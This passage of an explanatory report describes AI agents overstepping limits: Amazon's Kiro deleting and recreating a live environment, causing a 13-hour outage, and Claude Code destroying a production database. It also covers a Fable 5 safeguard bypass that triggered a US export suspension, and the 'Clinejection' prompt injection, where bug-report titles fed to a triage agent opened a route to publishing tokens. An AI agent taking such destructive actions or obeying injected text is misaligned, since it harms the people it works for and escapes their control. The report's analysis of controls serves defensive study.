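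Customers had to do more than reroute requests. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised them to find every internal tool and agent that could call the models, including through aliases and automatic upgrades to the newest version. They also had to find out which foreign employees had access and whether a supplier might keep sending requests to a suspended model. Before moving work elsewhere, some had to check that their validation rules and promises to clients allowed it.

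One customer, a Californian company called Legion LegalTech that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government on 23 June. The company, whose developers include Canadians working from Canada, called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute also lost access to the models while it was testing them for safety.

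### How much customers lost

Fable 5 had been available for only three days when it was withdrawn. Most services that had worked on 8 June could return to the model they were using then, and Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout. Most users therefore did not yet depend on Fable 5. Legion's claim is hard to reconcile with this timing, although a firm that had rebuilt its product around Fable 5 in those three days would have had some work to undo. Legion's complaint also cites a different harm, the competitive position it says it lost during the suspension.

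The best estimate of the lost capability comes from Anthropic's own figures. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing problems in real software projects, Fable 5 solved 80.3% of tasks and Opus 4.8, the obvious replacement, solved 69.2%, according to Claude Marketplaces, a digest of product news. At those rates, a team that gave its agents 50 tasks a day would have had about 67 more failures with Opus 4.8 over the twelve weekdays of the suspension. If each took an hour of an engineer's time, the team would have lost about eight working days. Opus 4.8 also cost half as much per unit of text, so some teams may have saved more than they lost.

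A benchmark made up of separate tasks could understate how much users lost on very long tasks. Anthropic reported that the payments company Stripe had used Fable 5 to convert a 50-million-line codebase in a day, work that it estimated would take a team more than two months by hand. Anyone who had planned such a job for the second half of June had to wait or redesign it. Security teams using Mythos 5 lost more than ordinary programmers because they had chosen it for abilities that Opus 4.8 did not match.

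The substitute was also not fully reliable. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) reports 42 minutes of elevated errors on 17 June, and The Next Web's *Claude’s latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026) reports trouble with several Claude models on 23 June. Neither report connects the errors to displaced Fable 5 traffic, and Anthropic had similar problems in ordinary months too.

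### The dispute over the bypass

The government acted after Amazon's researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic, rents computers to it and sells its models, so it had commercial reasons to keep Fable 5 on the market. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. On this account, the export control was a last resort. Centre Law Group finds that case persuasive in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. If officials believe a foreign user might obtain a dangerous capability, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical argument later.

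Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws that were already public. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to demonstrate an attack, but every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic argued that if such a narrow finding justified a recall, no company could release a new model. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but said they should do so through a transparent process set out in statute.

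The two sides are partly addressing different questions. Anthropic's tests concern the harm that this bypass did. They do not settle whether a bypass found within three days of launch was a warning about safeguards meant to block access to much greater abilities. Anthropic responds that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. By its account, researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre also agreed that the safeguards were very strong. The government published no technical evidence that outsiders could use to check either side's claims.

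The government's choice of target also raised suspicion. It reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking ability, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who was already in a dispute with Anthropic, celebrated the order. However, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, so hostility to one company does not fully explain the order. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) attributes the reversal to the availability of comparable models elsewhere, but the new safeguards and promises Anthropic offered could equally explain it.

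### The terms of the return

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. The company also promised to give the government early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, to report serious jailbreaks promptly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick had reserved the right to change the licence requirements again if circumstances changed.

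Within days, users complained that Fable 5 had become worse. They reported more restrictions on coding and refusals of basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The coding complaint is well supported, because Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Zheng (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*, told customers of the hosting company Vercel that the model was the same but the classifiers had changed, and advised them to set up a fallback model for blocked requests. The biology complaint is weaker evidence of a change, because Fable 5 had restricted some biology questions from the start.

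Few measurements of these fallbacks exist. Rentier Digital, a blog, logged 42 requests over four days and found that the fallback notice kept appearing on one kind of task, but the log covers only one user, and there is no comparable log from before the suspension. At launch, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that about 8% of the tasks in its index fell back, mostly on scientific questions, according to AI Radar's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5*. Repeating that test on the restored model would give better evidence than users' impressions.

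Even a low rate of false alarms matters for agents. If the classifier wrongly blocks 1% of requests at random, 63% of tasks that need a hundred requests will include at least one step done by the weaker model. A person at a keyboard sees the notice, but when an agent works overnight, the notice may sit in a log that nobody reads, which is close to silent degradation.

### The Pentagon orders itself off Claude

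Anthropic had already lost a customer because of a government order. Its contracts barred the US military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February, Hegseth demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses" by the 27th, and Anthropic refused, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 3 March, he designated the use of Claude in his department's systems a supply-chain risk. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic products as soon as practical and within 180 days, by 2 September.

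| | Commerce directive | Pentagon designation |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to act | The supplier | The customer and its contractors |
| What they had to remove | Two new models | All Anthropic products in the department's systems |
| Time allowed | About 90 minutes | Up to 180 days |
| Nearest substitute | An older model from Anthropic | A model from another supplier |
| Status | Lifted on 30 June | Upheld on appeal, with a request for rehearing |

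The Pentagon had far more to replace, because the order ruled out falling back to an older Claude. Its forces had used Claude during strikes on Iran shortly before, according to Reuters reports cited in Gulf Times' *Anthropic has strong case against Pentagon blacklisting*. The six-month limit suggests that officials did not think they could remove Claude immediately, although procurement offices usually move slowly anyway.

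Many more companies had a stake in whether the designation reached beyond the Pentagon, and how far. Hegseth declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, according to Lawfare. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the designation covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts. Some customers were already looking for alternatives, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Sues Department of Defense Over Supply-Chain-Risk Designation*. Customers unsure of their legal position may leave even if Amodei is right.

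Hegseth acted under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged him in federal courts in Washington and California. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under one of the statutes 2–1. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with the California court's ruling on the parallel designation. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected on 20 November that the full court would agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

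### Open weights, domestic models and contracts

A second American supplier would have protected customers against an order that named only Anthropic's models. It offers less protection against a policy that covers every advanced American model, and the limits on GPT-5.6 show that such a policy is possible. In the beta-factor model described earlier, a shared government is another common cause of failure, which engineers at either supplier cannot fix.

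Open-weight models protect best against withdrawal, since nobody can switch off a copy that already runs on a customer's own machines. They may also have some legal protection, because the export rules exempt software already in wide circulation. But they are less capable on the hardest work, and customers must pay for hardware and staff. The capability gap varies by task. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7 could match Fable 5 on the disputed flaws, but this is a narrow case that Anthropic chose to show that the bypass gave attackers little. Tech Brew's *Anthropic’s top models are back* reports more broadly that a Chinese model matched a leading American one on important cybersecurity benchmarks. A Pentagon contractor could hardly replace Claude with a Chinese model, however, so it may not be allowed to use the best open model.

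The shutdown also strengthened calls for domestic AI. ChinaTechNews' *Tech experts pitch for Sovereign AI* (2026) reported that Indian technology leaders called it a wake-up call the next day, while acknowledging no direct impact so far. Javier (2026), in *Why Claude Fable should have us thinking about AI Sovereignty*, made a similar case from the Philippines. A domestic supplier protects customers from a foreign government's orders but not from their own government's. American customers lost access in June along with everyone else, even though their supplier was domestic. A national model that runs on imported chips or a foreign-owned cloud also remains exposed to part of the foreign risk.

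Contracts did not protect anyone's access to the models. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion says it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, but it sued the government, not Anthropic. A supplier facing criminal penalties will obey the order whatever it has promised its customers. Contracts can still require prompt notice, refunds, help with moving data, and continued access to older versions that an order does not cover.

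For most customers in June, the easiest remedy was a setting that sent Fable 5's requests to Opus 4.8. Qualifying a model from another supplier means rewriting instructions, repeating tests and sometimes obtaining new approvals, which could easily take longer than the eight engineer-days in the example above. That work makes more sense as protection against an order like the Pentagon's, which removes every model from a supplier indefinitely, and for services that depend on capabilities only the newest models have.

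## Amazon's Kiro agent and the 13-hour outage of December 2025

In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon makes and sells, change a live system. A service that customers use to track their cloud spending then went down for 13 hours. Kiro caused this outage while working normally, whereas in the September outages and the June withdrawal, AI agents caused trouble by stopping.

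### Two accounts of the outage

The Financial Times reported the outage in February 2026, citing four people familiar with it. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. An environment is the running software, machines and settings that a service needs. A senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervening, and called the result "small but entirely foreseeable".

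In a published correction, Amazon attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". It said the event affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had enquired about it. AWS told The Decoder that the region was one of two in mainland China. Amazon called the event brief, but its correction gives no duration, so the 13-hour figure comes only from the newspaper's sources.

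Amazon employees also described a second incident, involving another of the company's coding tools, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere within Amazon.

Amazon has a commercial interest in defending Kiro, and some of its engineers may have a grievance, since Gizmodo reports that the company pressed them to use Kiro instead of rival tools they preferred. The two accounts still agree that engineers used Kiro, that the engineer involved had wider permissions than intended, and that a service failed.

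Cost Explorer is not critical infrastructure, since most customers can wait a day for a chart of their spending. But an agent with the same permissions could have deleted a more important service in the same way.

### How a valid command did the damage

A cloud system decides what a program may do by checking the role, or named set of permissions, attached to the program's credentials. According to the Financial Times, AWS treated Kiro as an extension of the engineer operating it and gave it the same permissions. The engineer's role allowed the deletion, so the access controls let Kiro's command through.

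Two further checks could have stopped the command. AWS would normally require a second person to approve such a change, but the engineers in both incidents didn't need that approval. According to Amazon, Kiro also asks for authorisation by default before taking any action. Either someone had changed that setting or the engineer saw the proposed deletion and accepted it, but Amazon did not specify which in its correction. "User error" is a natural description if a person read and approved the command, but a less complete one if nobody saw it before it ran.

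Engineers often delete a broken test environment and build a new one because this can be quicker than finding the fault, so Kiro's choice was not absurd. But on a live system, the same repair makes the service unavailable to customers until the rebuild is complete.

### Could any tool or person have done the same?

Amazon said the same problem could arise with "any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". This is true as far as permissions go, because a script or a person with that role could also have deleted the environment. Ordinary automation has done more damage than Kiro did, as in the AWS outage of October 2025, when a routine clean-up job did the deleting.

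Amazon's claim is about what can happen, but the risk depends on how often it does. A script deletes an environment only if somebody has written that step into it. An engineer repairing a billing tool could delete the whole environment, but would probably hesitate or ask a colleague first. Kiro chose how to reach the goal its users gave it, which is the feature of agents that Reed and colleagues identify. A role that is safe enough for a cautious engineer may therefore be too broad for an agent.

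An engineer or an agent with this role could cause the outage by mistakenly issuing a destructive command. But if engineers made that mistake once in 10,000 repairs and agents made it five times in 10,000, handing the repairs to agents would multiply such outages by five. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence of more frequent mistakes with AI tools, but its correction gives no error rates, so outsiders cannot use it to check that claim.

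Kiro's error was its decision to delete the environment. The broad role and the missing second approval let that decision affect customers, and the slow rebuild prolonged the outage. Amazon's account of the outage's size is more convincing than its account of the error.

Amazon's remedies included staff training and mandatory peer review for production access, meaning access to the live systems that customers use. These measures are consistent with Amazon's explanation of user error, since companies add safeguards after human mistakes too, and tighter access rules are to be expected if access was the fault. The Decoder disagrees, seeing a tension between that explanation and the decision to add safeguards afterwards. A better objection, which The Stack touched on, is that the new review may not cover agents. A colleague could approve an engineer's access once, and an agent could then use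 it to run a hundred commands that nobody had reviewed.

### Amazon's retail incidents of March 2026

Amazon's shopping site had a much more damaging week in early March. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports four high-severity incidents, one of which kept shoppers from checkout, prices and their account information for six hours. The loss figures come from internal documents that Business Insider obtained and NDTV relayed. On 2 March, wrong delivery times at checkout led to about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, and Amazon's AI tool Q was part of the cause. On 5 March, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders after someone deployed a production change without the formal documentation and approval process.

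An internal document prepared for a meeting the following week originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. The Financial Times, which saw both versions, reported that the reference was deleted before the meeting.

Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools and that none had involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon described the cause as "unrelated to AI", which goes too far, because the tool's advice contributed to the incident. An engineer reading the old page could have made the same mistake, but an assistant can repeat the outdated answer to everyone who asks, perhaps without showing how old the page is, so one bad page can cause many errors.

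Amazon's reply discussed incidents from a single week, while the document's deleted reference described a trend over several months, so both could be accurate. The deletion does not show whether the claim was accurate, since an editor might have removed it because it was unsupported or because it was embarrassing.

The lost orders are better evidence of what made the incidents large. The 5 March outage accounts for 98% of the orders lost on the two days, and according to NDTV, the documents trace it to a skipped approval process. Amazon said that its systems had let a user error have a "broader impact than it should have". Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*, an extract from Business Insider's report, adds that in some failures the rule requiring two people to authorise a change was missing or bypassed.

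Reports conflict over whether Amazon then introduced new approval rules. According to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied this to Fortune (2026), but Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the online shop's infrastructure, told staff that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important systems. Documents reported by Business Insider describe a 90-day reset covering about 335 such systems, which required engineers to have two people review each change, record it in an approval tool and pass automated reliability checks.

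Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* reports both the reset and the denial, which are compatible if the reset applied to every change to those systems, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Such a rule is also easier to enforce than one for AI-assisted changes, because nobody has to establish how much AI help an engineer had.

### A deleted course database

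Nolan (2026) reported in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* that Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was using Anthropic's Claude Code to update a new website when he noticed that it was destroying the site's live network, services and database, which held years of course data. A setup mistake on his new laptop had given the automation the wrong information about which systems were real and which were safe to delete, so it removed the production system when it should only have cleaned up duplicates.

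AWS support helped Grigorev recover the data. He blamed himself for relying too heavily on the agent and concluded that by letting it both write and run the changes, he had removed the safeguards that should have caught the mistake. Claude Code can ask for permission before actions the user specifies, but some programmers let it decide more on its own to save time.

As with Kiro, the agent had valid access and nobody stopped the deletion in time. Grigorev's setup mistake gives Amazon's argument more support here, because a conventional clean-up script could have acted on the same wrong information. But he might have read a list of planned deletions more carefully if he had been about to run them himself.

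### Do agents' changes fail more often?

The available studies suggest that AI-written code contains more defects than human code, but they do not show how often it causes outages. CodeRabbit, which sells code review, examined 470 open-source pull requests and found about 1.7 times as many issues in the AI-written ones, according to Nolan. The security company Apiiro found that developers using AI introduced roughly ten times as many security issues as those not using it. Both companies benefit from concern about AI code, and Apiiro's comparison may partly reflect how much more code those developers produce.

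METR, which evaluates AI systems and has no such product to sell, found that human reviewers would have rejected half of the AI solutions that passed a prominent coding test. Code rejected for poor quality would not necessarily have caused an outage, because many defects are harmless and reviewers catch others. David Loker, CodeRabbit's vice president of AI, described code that looked valid and might have passed a quick review, but would have taken down his company's production database. His team found the fault before releasing the code.

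Incident reports are a poor guide to failure rates because agents now write so much code. JetBrains' survey, discussed earlier, put the agents' share at about 47%. If agents' code were exactly as reliable as human code, agents would still appear in nearly half of the outages that code changes cause. If it had 1.7 times as many faults, the total would be

0.47 × 1.7 + 0.53 × 1 = 1.33

times the all-human level, and agents would account for 60% of it. The two figures come from different samples, so this is only an illustration. It shows that Amazon's "coincidence" is plausible for a single incident, and also that a moderate fall in quality could be hard to see in a short list of outages. A useful study would count outages per thousand changes on systems of similar importance, for agents and people separately.

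If each change is 1.7 times as likely to fail and agents also double the number of changes a team makes, the team will have 3.4 times as many failures. To keep total damage constant, it would have to cut the average damage per failure by about 70%.

### Controls and what they cost in speed

The main ways to limit that damage predate AI agents. They differ in how well they would stop a mistaken deletion and how much they slow ordinary work.

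| Control | Effect on a mistaken deletion | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate identity for the agent | Helps if the agent's role is narrower than the engineer's | Setup time, then very little |
| Least privilege | Blocks it if the role excludes deletion | A delay when a job needs a permission the agent lacks |
| Deletion protection | Blocks it unless the agent can turn the protection off | An extra step for each genuine deletion |
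| Staged rollout | Little help when there is only one copy | Often hours per change |
| Tested rollback | Shortens the outage | Rehearsals and slower database work |
| Approval of irreversible actions | Blocks it if the reviewer is paying attention | Minutes or hours per approval |

*AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證* (林, 2026) reports that companies have often run several programs under one shared role, so a break-in at one exposes everything the role can reach. In December 2026, a year after the Kiro outage, AWS previewed a service that gives each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials. One type of credential lasts at most an hour, and another lasts 12 hours by default. Short lifetimes limit what a thief can do with a stolen credential, but they don't stop an agent from deleting a database, which takes only seconds. The separate identity is more useful against the agent's own mistakes.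 A company can give the agent fewer permissions than the engineer, see in the logs which of them acted, and cut off the agent without locking out the person repairing the damage.

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes how Kiro's own operations team now applies this principle. When an alarm sounds, an agent investigates with read-only access to the team's AWS accounts. In one case, it posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds after an alarm at 2:33 am, and the engineer on call decided what to do next. The team is describing its own product, and one fast diagnosis does not show how often the agent is wrong. Still, the read-only limit slowed the agent little, because 96.9% of its tool calls only read information.

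At that rate, an investigation with 200 calls would include about six that do something else. If each needed its own ten-minute approval, the agent would wait an hour. Grouping them into one request would cut the wait to ten minutes.

A narrow role also limits what outsiders can do if they manipulate the agent. But it is hard to keep narrow, because busy engineers are tempted to widen it whenever a request is refused. AWS also warns that when agents delegate work to one another, after several delegations an agent may be able to do things that the original user never authorised.

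Deletion protection is a setting that makes a cloud system refuse to delete a resource until someone turns the setting off. Some systems instead keep deleted data for a few days. Either safeguard has almost no effect on normal work, but the agent must not have permission to change the setting. Otherwise, an agent trying to rebuild an environment may turn off the protection as part of the job.

In a staged rollout, a change goes first to a small share of users. If a team releases a change to 1%, 10%, 50% and then all of its users, waiting an hour between stages, the release takes three hours instead of a few minutes. If a fault like the one on 5 March appeared at the first stage, it would reach only 1% of shoppers, and Amazon might lose about 63,000 orders even if the fault lasted just as long. Agents make staging harder, since a team that releases 50 changes a day will have several in progress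 at once and may not know which one caused a problem.

Rollback means returning to the last working version, which may take minutes for code. Data is harder to restore, and some of Amazon's retail failures corrupted data that took hours to repair, according to Briefly. Restoring from a nightly backup can lose up to a day of new records. An agent that can delete the database should not be able to delete its backups. A team can test its backups by restoring one, which takes staff time but does not delay everyday changes. Some database changes also need an extra release so that the old version of the software can still read the new data.

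Human approval slows agents most when every action requires it. Wheatley (2026) observes in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* that many users feel this defeats the purpose of automation, because agents spend so much time waiting. Twenty approvals a day at 15 minutes each would add five hours of waiting. Frequent requests also encourage people to approve without reading. One Amazon engineer told Nolan that some colleagues had become so reliant on AI that they "stop reviewing the code altogether". If a team requires approval only for irreversible actions, such as deleting data, reviewers get few requests and have more reason to read each one, though their ability to judge it still depends on their own skills.

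Automatic rules can handle many of the remaining decisions without delay. Amazon's *Latest AgentCore innovations help customers build, deploy, and scale production-ready AI agents* (2025) announced one such control in the same month as the Kiro outage. It runs outside the agent's code and blocks unauthorised actions, so the agent cannot bypass it through its reasoning. A year later, AWS previewed Greenlight, which uses mathematical proof to check that an agent will stay within its rules. A proof can cover every situation the rules describe, including those that nobody thought to test.

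Writing the rules takes the most time, and a proof is reliable only if the information behind them is correct. A rule against deleting production databases would have stopped Kiro if it had covered Cost Explorer's environment. It might not have helped Grigorev, whose automation relied on incorrect information about which system was in production.

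## Two supply-chain attacks of early 2026: the Cline triage agent and the LiteLLM gateway

Kiro deleted a system that its users had asked it to repair, but the harm in February and March 2026 came from outsiders. They published altered versions of two programs that developers already trusted, the open-source coding agent Cline and the open-source model gateway LiteLLM.

Most programs rely on packages of shared code, which an installer downloads from a package registry such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. The registry accepts a new version of a package from anyone who has its publishing token, a long password used by software. Many projects store this token in their release pipeline so that they can publish new versions automatically. The pipeline often runs on GitHub Actions, a service that runs prepared jobs, called workflows, on a schedule or in response to events such as a new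 bug report. Someone who steals the token can publish under the project's name, and many users' machines will install the new version automatically.

### From a bug report to Cline's publishing tokens

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added an agent that used Anthropic's Claude to sort incoming bug reports. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by filing a report. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), it could run commands on the machine where it worked. The workflow copied each report's title into the agent's instructions, exposing the agent to prompt injection that could let a stranger run code inside Cline's pipeline.

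The agent could read the project's code and comment on reports, but it could not change the code. The only secret it could reach directly was a key for Anthropic's API, according to *Clinejection* (2026) by Adnan Khan, the security researcher who reported the flaw. However, the agent's workflow shared a cache, a store of files saved for reuse, with the workflow that published a test version of Cline every night. An attacker in control of the agent could replace cached files with altered ones, which the nightly workflow would then run with access to the publishing tokens.

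Those tokens could also publish finished releases. The two marketplaces that carry Cline's editor extension tie each token to the publisher, so it covers everything the publisher offers. On npm, Cline used one package for both test and finished versions. Cline had recently celebrated 5 million installs. When Khan tried the injection on a copy of the project, the model, Claude Opus 4.5, ran his code every time.

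### An ignored warning and a surviving token

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. He tried again on 8 January, on 18 January with a direct message to Cline's chief executive, and on 7 February. He received only a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February, 39 days after the first report, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes.

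Somebody had probably broken in before Khan published the flaw. He found nightly runs from 31 January to 3 February that had failed in an unusual way, characteristic of a cache-attack tool he had released for researchers. If he read those failures correctly, his article did not cause the theft, although publishing an unpatched flaw does risk alerting attackers. The article did get the flaw closed, and Cline told him that its response time had been "unacceptable".

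Cline's next mistake did more damage. On 10 February someone wrote to Khan anonymously, claiming to hold working Cline tokens for npm and for OpenVSX, an extension marketplace. Khan forwarded the message. Cline replied the next day that it had revoked every old token, but it had deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The maintainers had checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but that page did not list the exposed one.

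At 3:26 am Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish Cline 2.3.0 on npm. It matched the previous version except for an added step that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent that users had not asked for. Automated monitoring by the security company StepSecurity flagged the release after about 14 minutes, according to grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 am, almost eight hours after the altered one. StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads in that time, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026).

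Cline rates the impact as low, citing the harmless addition and the "small exposure window". That rating is reasonable for the harm users suffered, but the route to the tokens was open for 50 days, and the npm token worked for eight more. Whoever installed OpenClaw on those machines could instead have installed software that stole passwords. Cline compared its releases from the whole period with its source code and found no other unauthorised version.

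Khan calls the bug-sorting agent the most obvious path for the intruder, and Cline's explanation of the incident starts there. But neither account identifies a bug report that carried the injected text, so neither proves that the intruder came in through the agent.

### How a security scanner exposed LiteLLM

LiteLLM lets a program send requests to more than 100 model APIs in one common format, according to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*. Companies run it as a gateway, and agent tools include it as a component. NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* (2026) describes it as one of the few options for managing access to models at scale.

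The attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a free Aqua Security program that scans software for known flaws. Many projects run Trivy inside their release pipelines, which hold their secrets. In late February, attackers exploited a badly configured workflow in the Trivy project and stole a privileged access token, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). BoostSecurity's *20 Days Later* (2026) counts at least 33 Aqua workflows that used that token. Aqua disclosed the break-in on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but some of the old ones still worked. On 19 March the attackers used them to publish a malicious Trivy release and to redirect 76 of the 77 version labels on Trivy's GitHub component to malicious code. The altered component copied secrets out of the pipeline and then ran the real scan, so users saw the results they expected.

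Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces how the attackers, who call themselves TeamPCP, moved from one project to the next.

| Date (2026) | What the attackers altered | What they could collect |
|---|---|---|
| 19 March | Trivy and its GitHub components | Secrets from pipelines that ran the scanner |
| 20 to 22 March | Dozens of npm packages | Publishing tokens for further packages |
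| 23 March | Tools from Checkmarx, another security company | More pipeline secrets |
| 24 March | LiteLLM | Keys and passwords from machines that installed it |
| 27 March | Telnyx, a package for telephone services | Keys and passwords from its users |

*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, names three weaknesses in the company's pipeline. Every step ran in one shared environment, the publishing tokens were stored there as fixed values, and the pipeline fetched the newest version of Trivy instead of pinning a known one. Fixing any one of these would probably have stopped the attack. For example, if publishing had run in a separate environment, the poisoned scanner would have had no publishing token to copy.

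This was a cascade, and the evidence for it is better than for the September outages because the order of events fits and the stolen token is a traceable link. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* traces the attack to a Checkmarx scanner, but the registry's *Incident Report* (PyPI, 2026) and LiteLLM's maintainers point to Trivy, and both PyPI and the maintainers were better placed to know.

### Forty minutes or two and a half hours

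The attackers published LiteLLM 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and version 1.82.8 at 10:52. Estimates of how long the two stayed available range from about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), to 2 hours and 32 minutes, according to PyPI. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI research tools and uses LiteLLM, gives 46 minutes.

PyPI's figure is right, and FutureSearch's own records support it. According to the timeline in FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026), one of its engineers downloaded a fresh copy of the bad version from PyPI at 11:58, 79 minutes after the first upload, so neither of the shorter figures can be correct. He emailed PyPI in the same minute, which matches PyPI's statement that it received its first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. Counting 2 hours and 32 minutes from the upload at 10:39 puts the quarantine at about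 13:11.

The two published download counts differ mainly because they cover different periods. FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads over 46 minutes, or about 1,000 a minute. PyPI counted more than 119,000 over the full period, or about 780 a minute. At that rate, LiteLLM's downloads passed Cline's total of 4,000 in roughly five minutes.

Download counts can overstate the number of victims, because an automated build may fetch the same package many times a day. The malicious code in version 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded the gateway part of LiteLLM, while the code in 1.82.8 ran whenever Python started. FutureSearch's treatment of 23,142 downloads of 1.82.8 as 23,142 infected environments is therefore too strong. But even one download into a company's release pipeline could expose enough secrets to start another attack.

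### The bug that gave the malware away

A plugin in the FutureSearch engineer's code editor needed LiteLLM and installed it that morning without him choosing to. It fetched the newest version six minutes after its release, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). The malware ran whenever Python started and then started Python again, so each copy launched another. About 11,000 processes soon froze his laptop, and he forced it to restart.

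He investigated with Claude Code, whose first answer was that the suspicious processes were not malware and were probably its own runaway jobs. He kept asking, and at 11:40, about half an hour into the search, Claude Code found the altered file in the LiteLLM package. FutureSearch published a warning at 12:02. The attackers then flooded the discussion on LiteLLM's GitHub page with bot comments to bury it and used a maintainer's stolen account to close it as "not planned", according to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* (2026).

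Luck clearly shortened the attack, but Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys* goes too far when it argues that without this bug the attackers would still have been stealing secrets unnoticed. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM, and three days later outsiders caught the altered Telnyx package, which carried different malware, after 1 hour and 45 minutes. Researchers were on the alert by then, so a well-written version of the LiteLLM malware might have lasted longer than the Telnyx package did. Even a day's delay would have been serious, because at 780 downloads a minute it would have meant more than a million downloads.

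### Why a gateway is a single point of failure

To switch between suppliers, a gateway needs a working key for each one. If a thief copies the keys for four suppliers from a company's gateway, the thief can spend the company's money at all four and may be able to read whatever data those accounts store. The company then has to replace all four keys. Canceling them at once cuts its agents off from every supplier until someone installs new keys, while installing the new keys first keeps the agents running but gives the thief more time to use the stolen ones. Adding a fifth supplier to the gateway would not help, since its key would be in the same place. The company could lower the risk by keeping a separate key for its backup supplier outside the gateway, but it would then have a second path to maintain.

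The March attack stopped short of the worst case because LiteLLM's official packaged gateway specified exact versions of its components, so its users were not affected. Those at risk had installed LiteLLM from PyPI, directly or through another tool. The malware stole any secrets it found on their machines, including cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys that engineers use to log in to servers. Many of these are worth more to a thief than a model supplier's key. LiteLLM stopped publishing new versions until 30 March, but users could stay on an older one, so they lost secrets and cleanup time more than service.

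### Did an AI bot break into Trivy?

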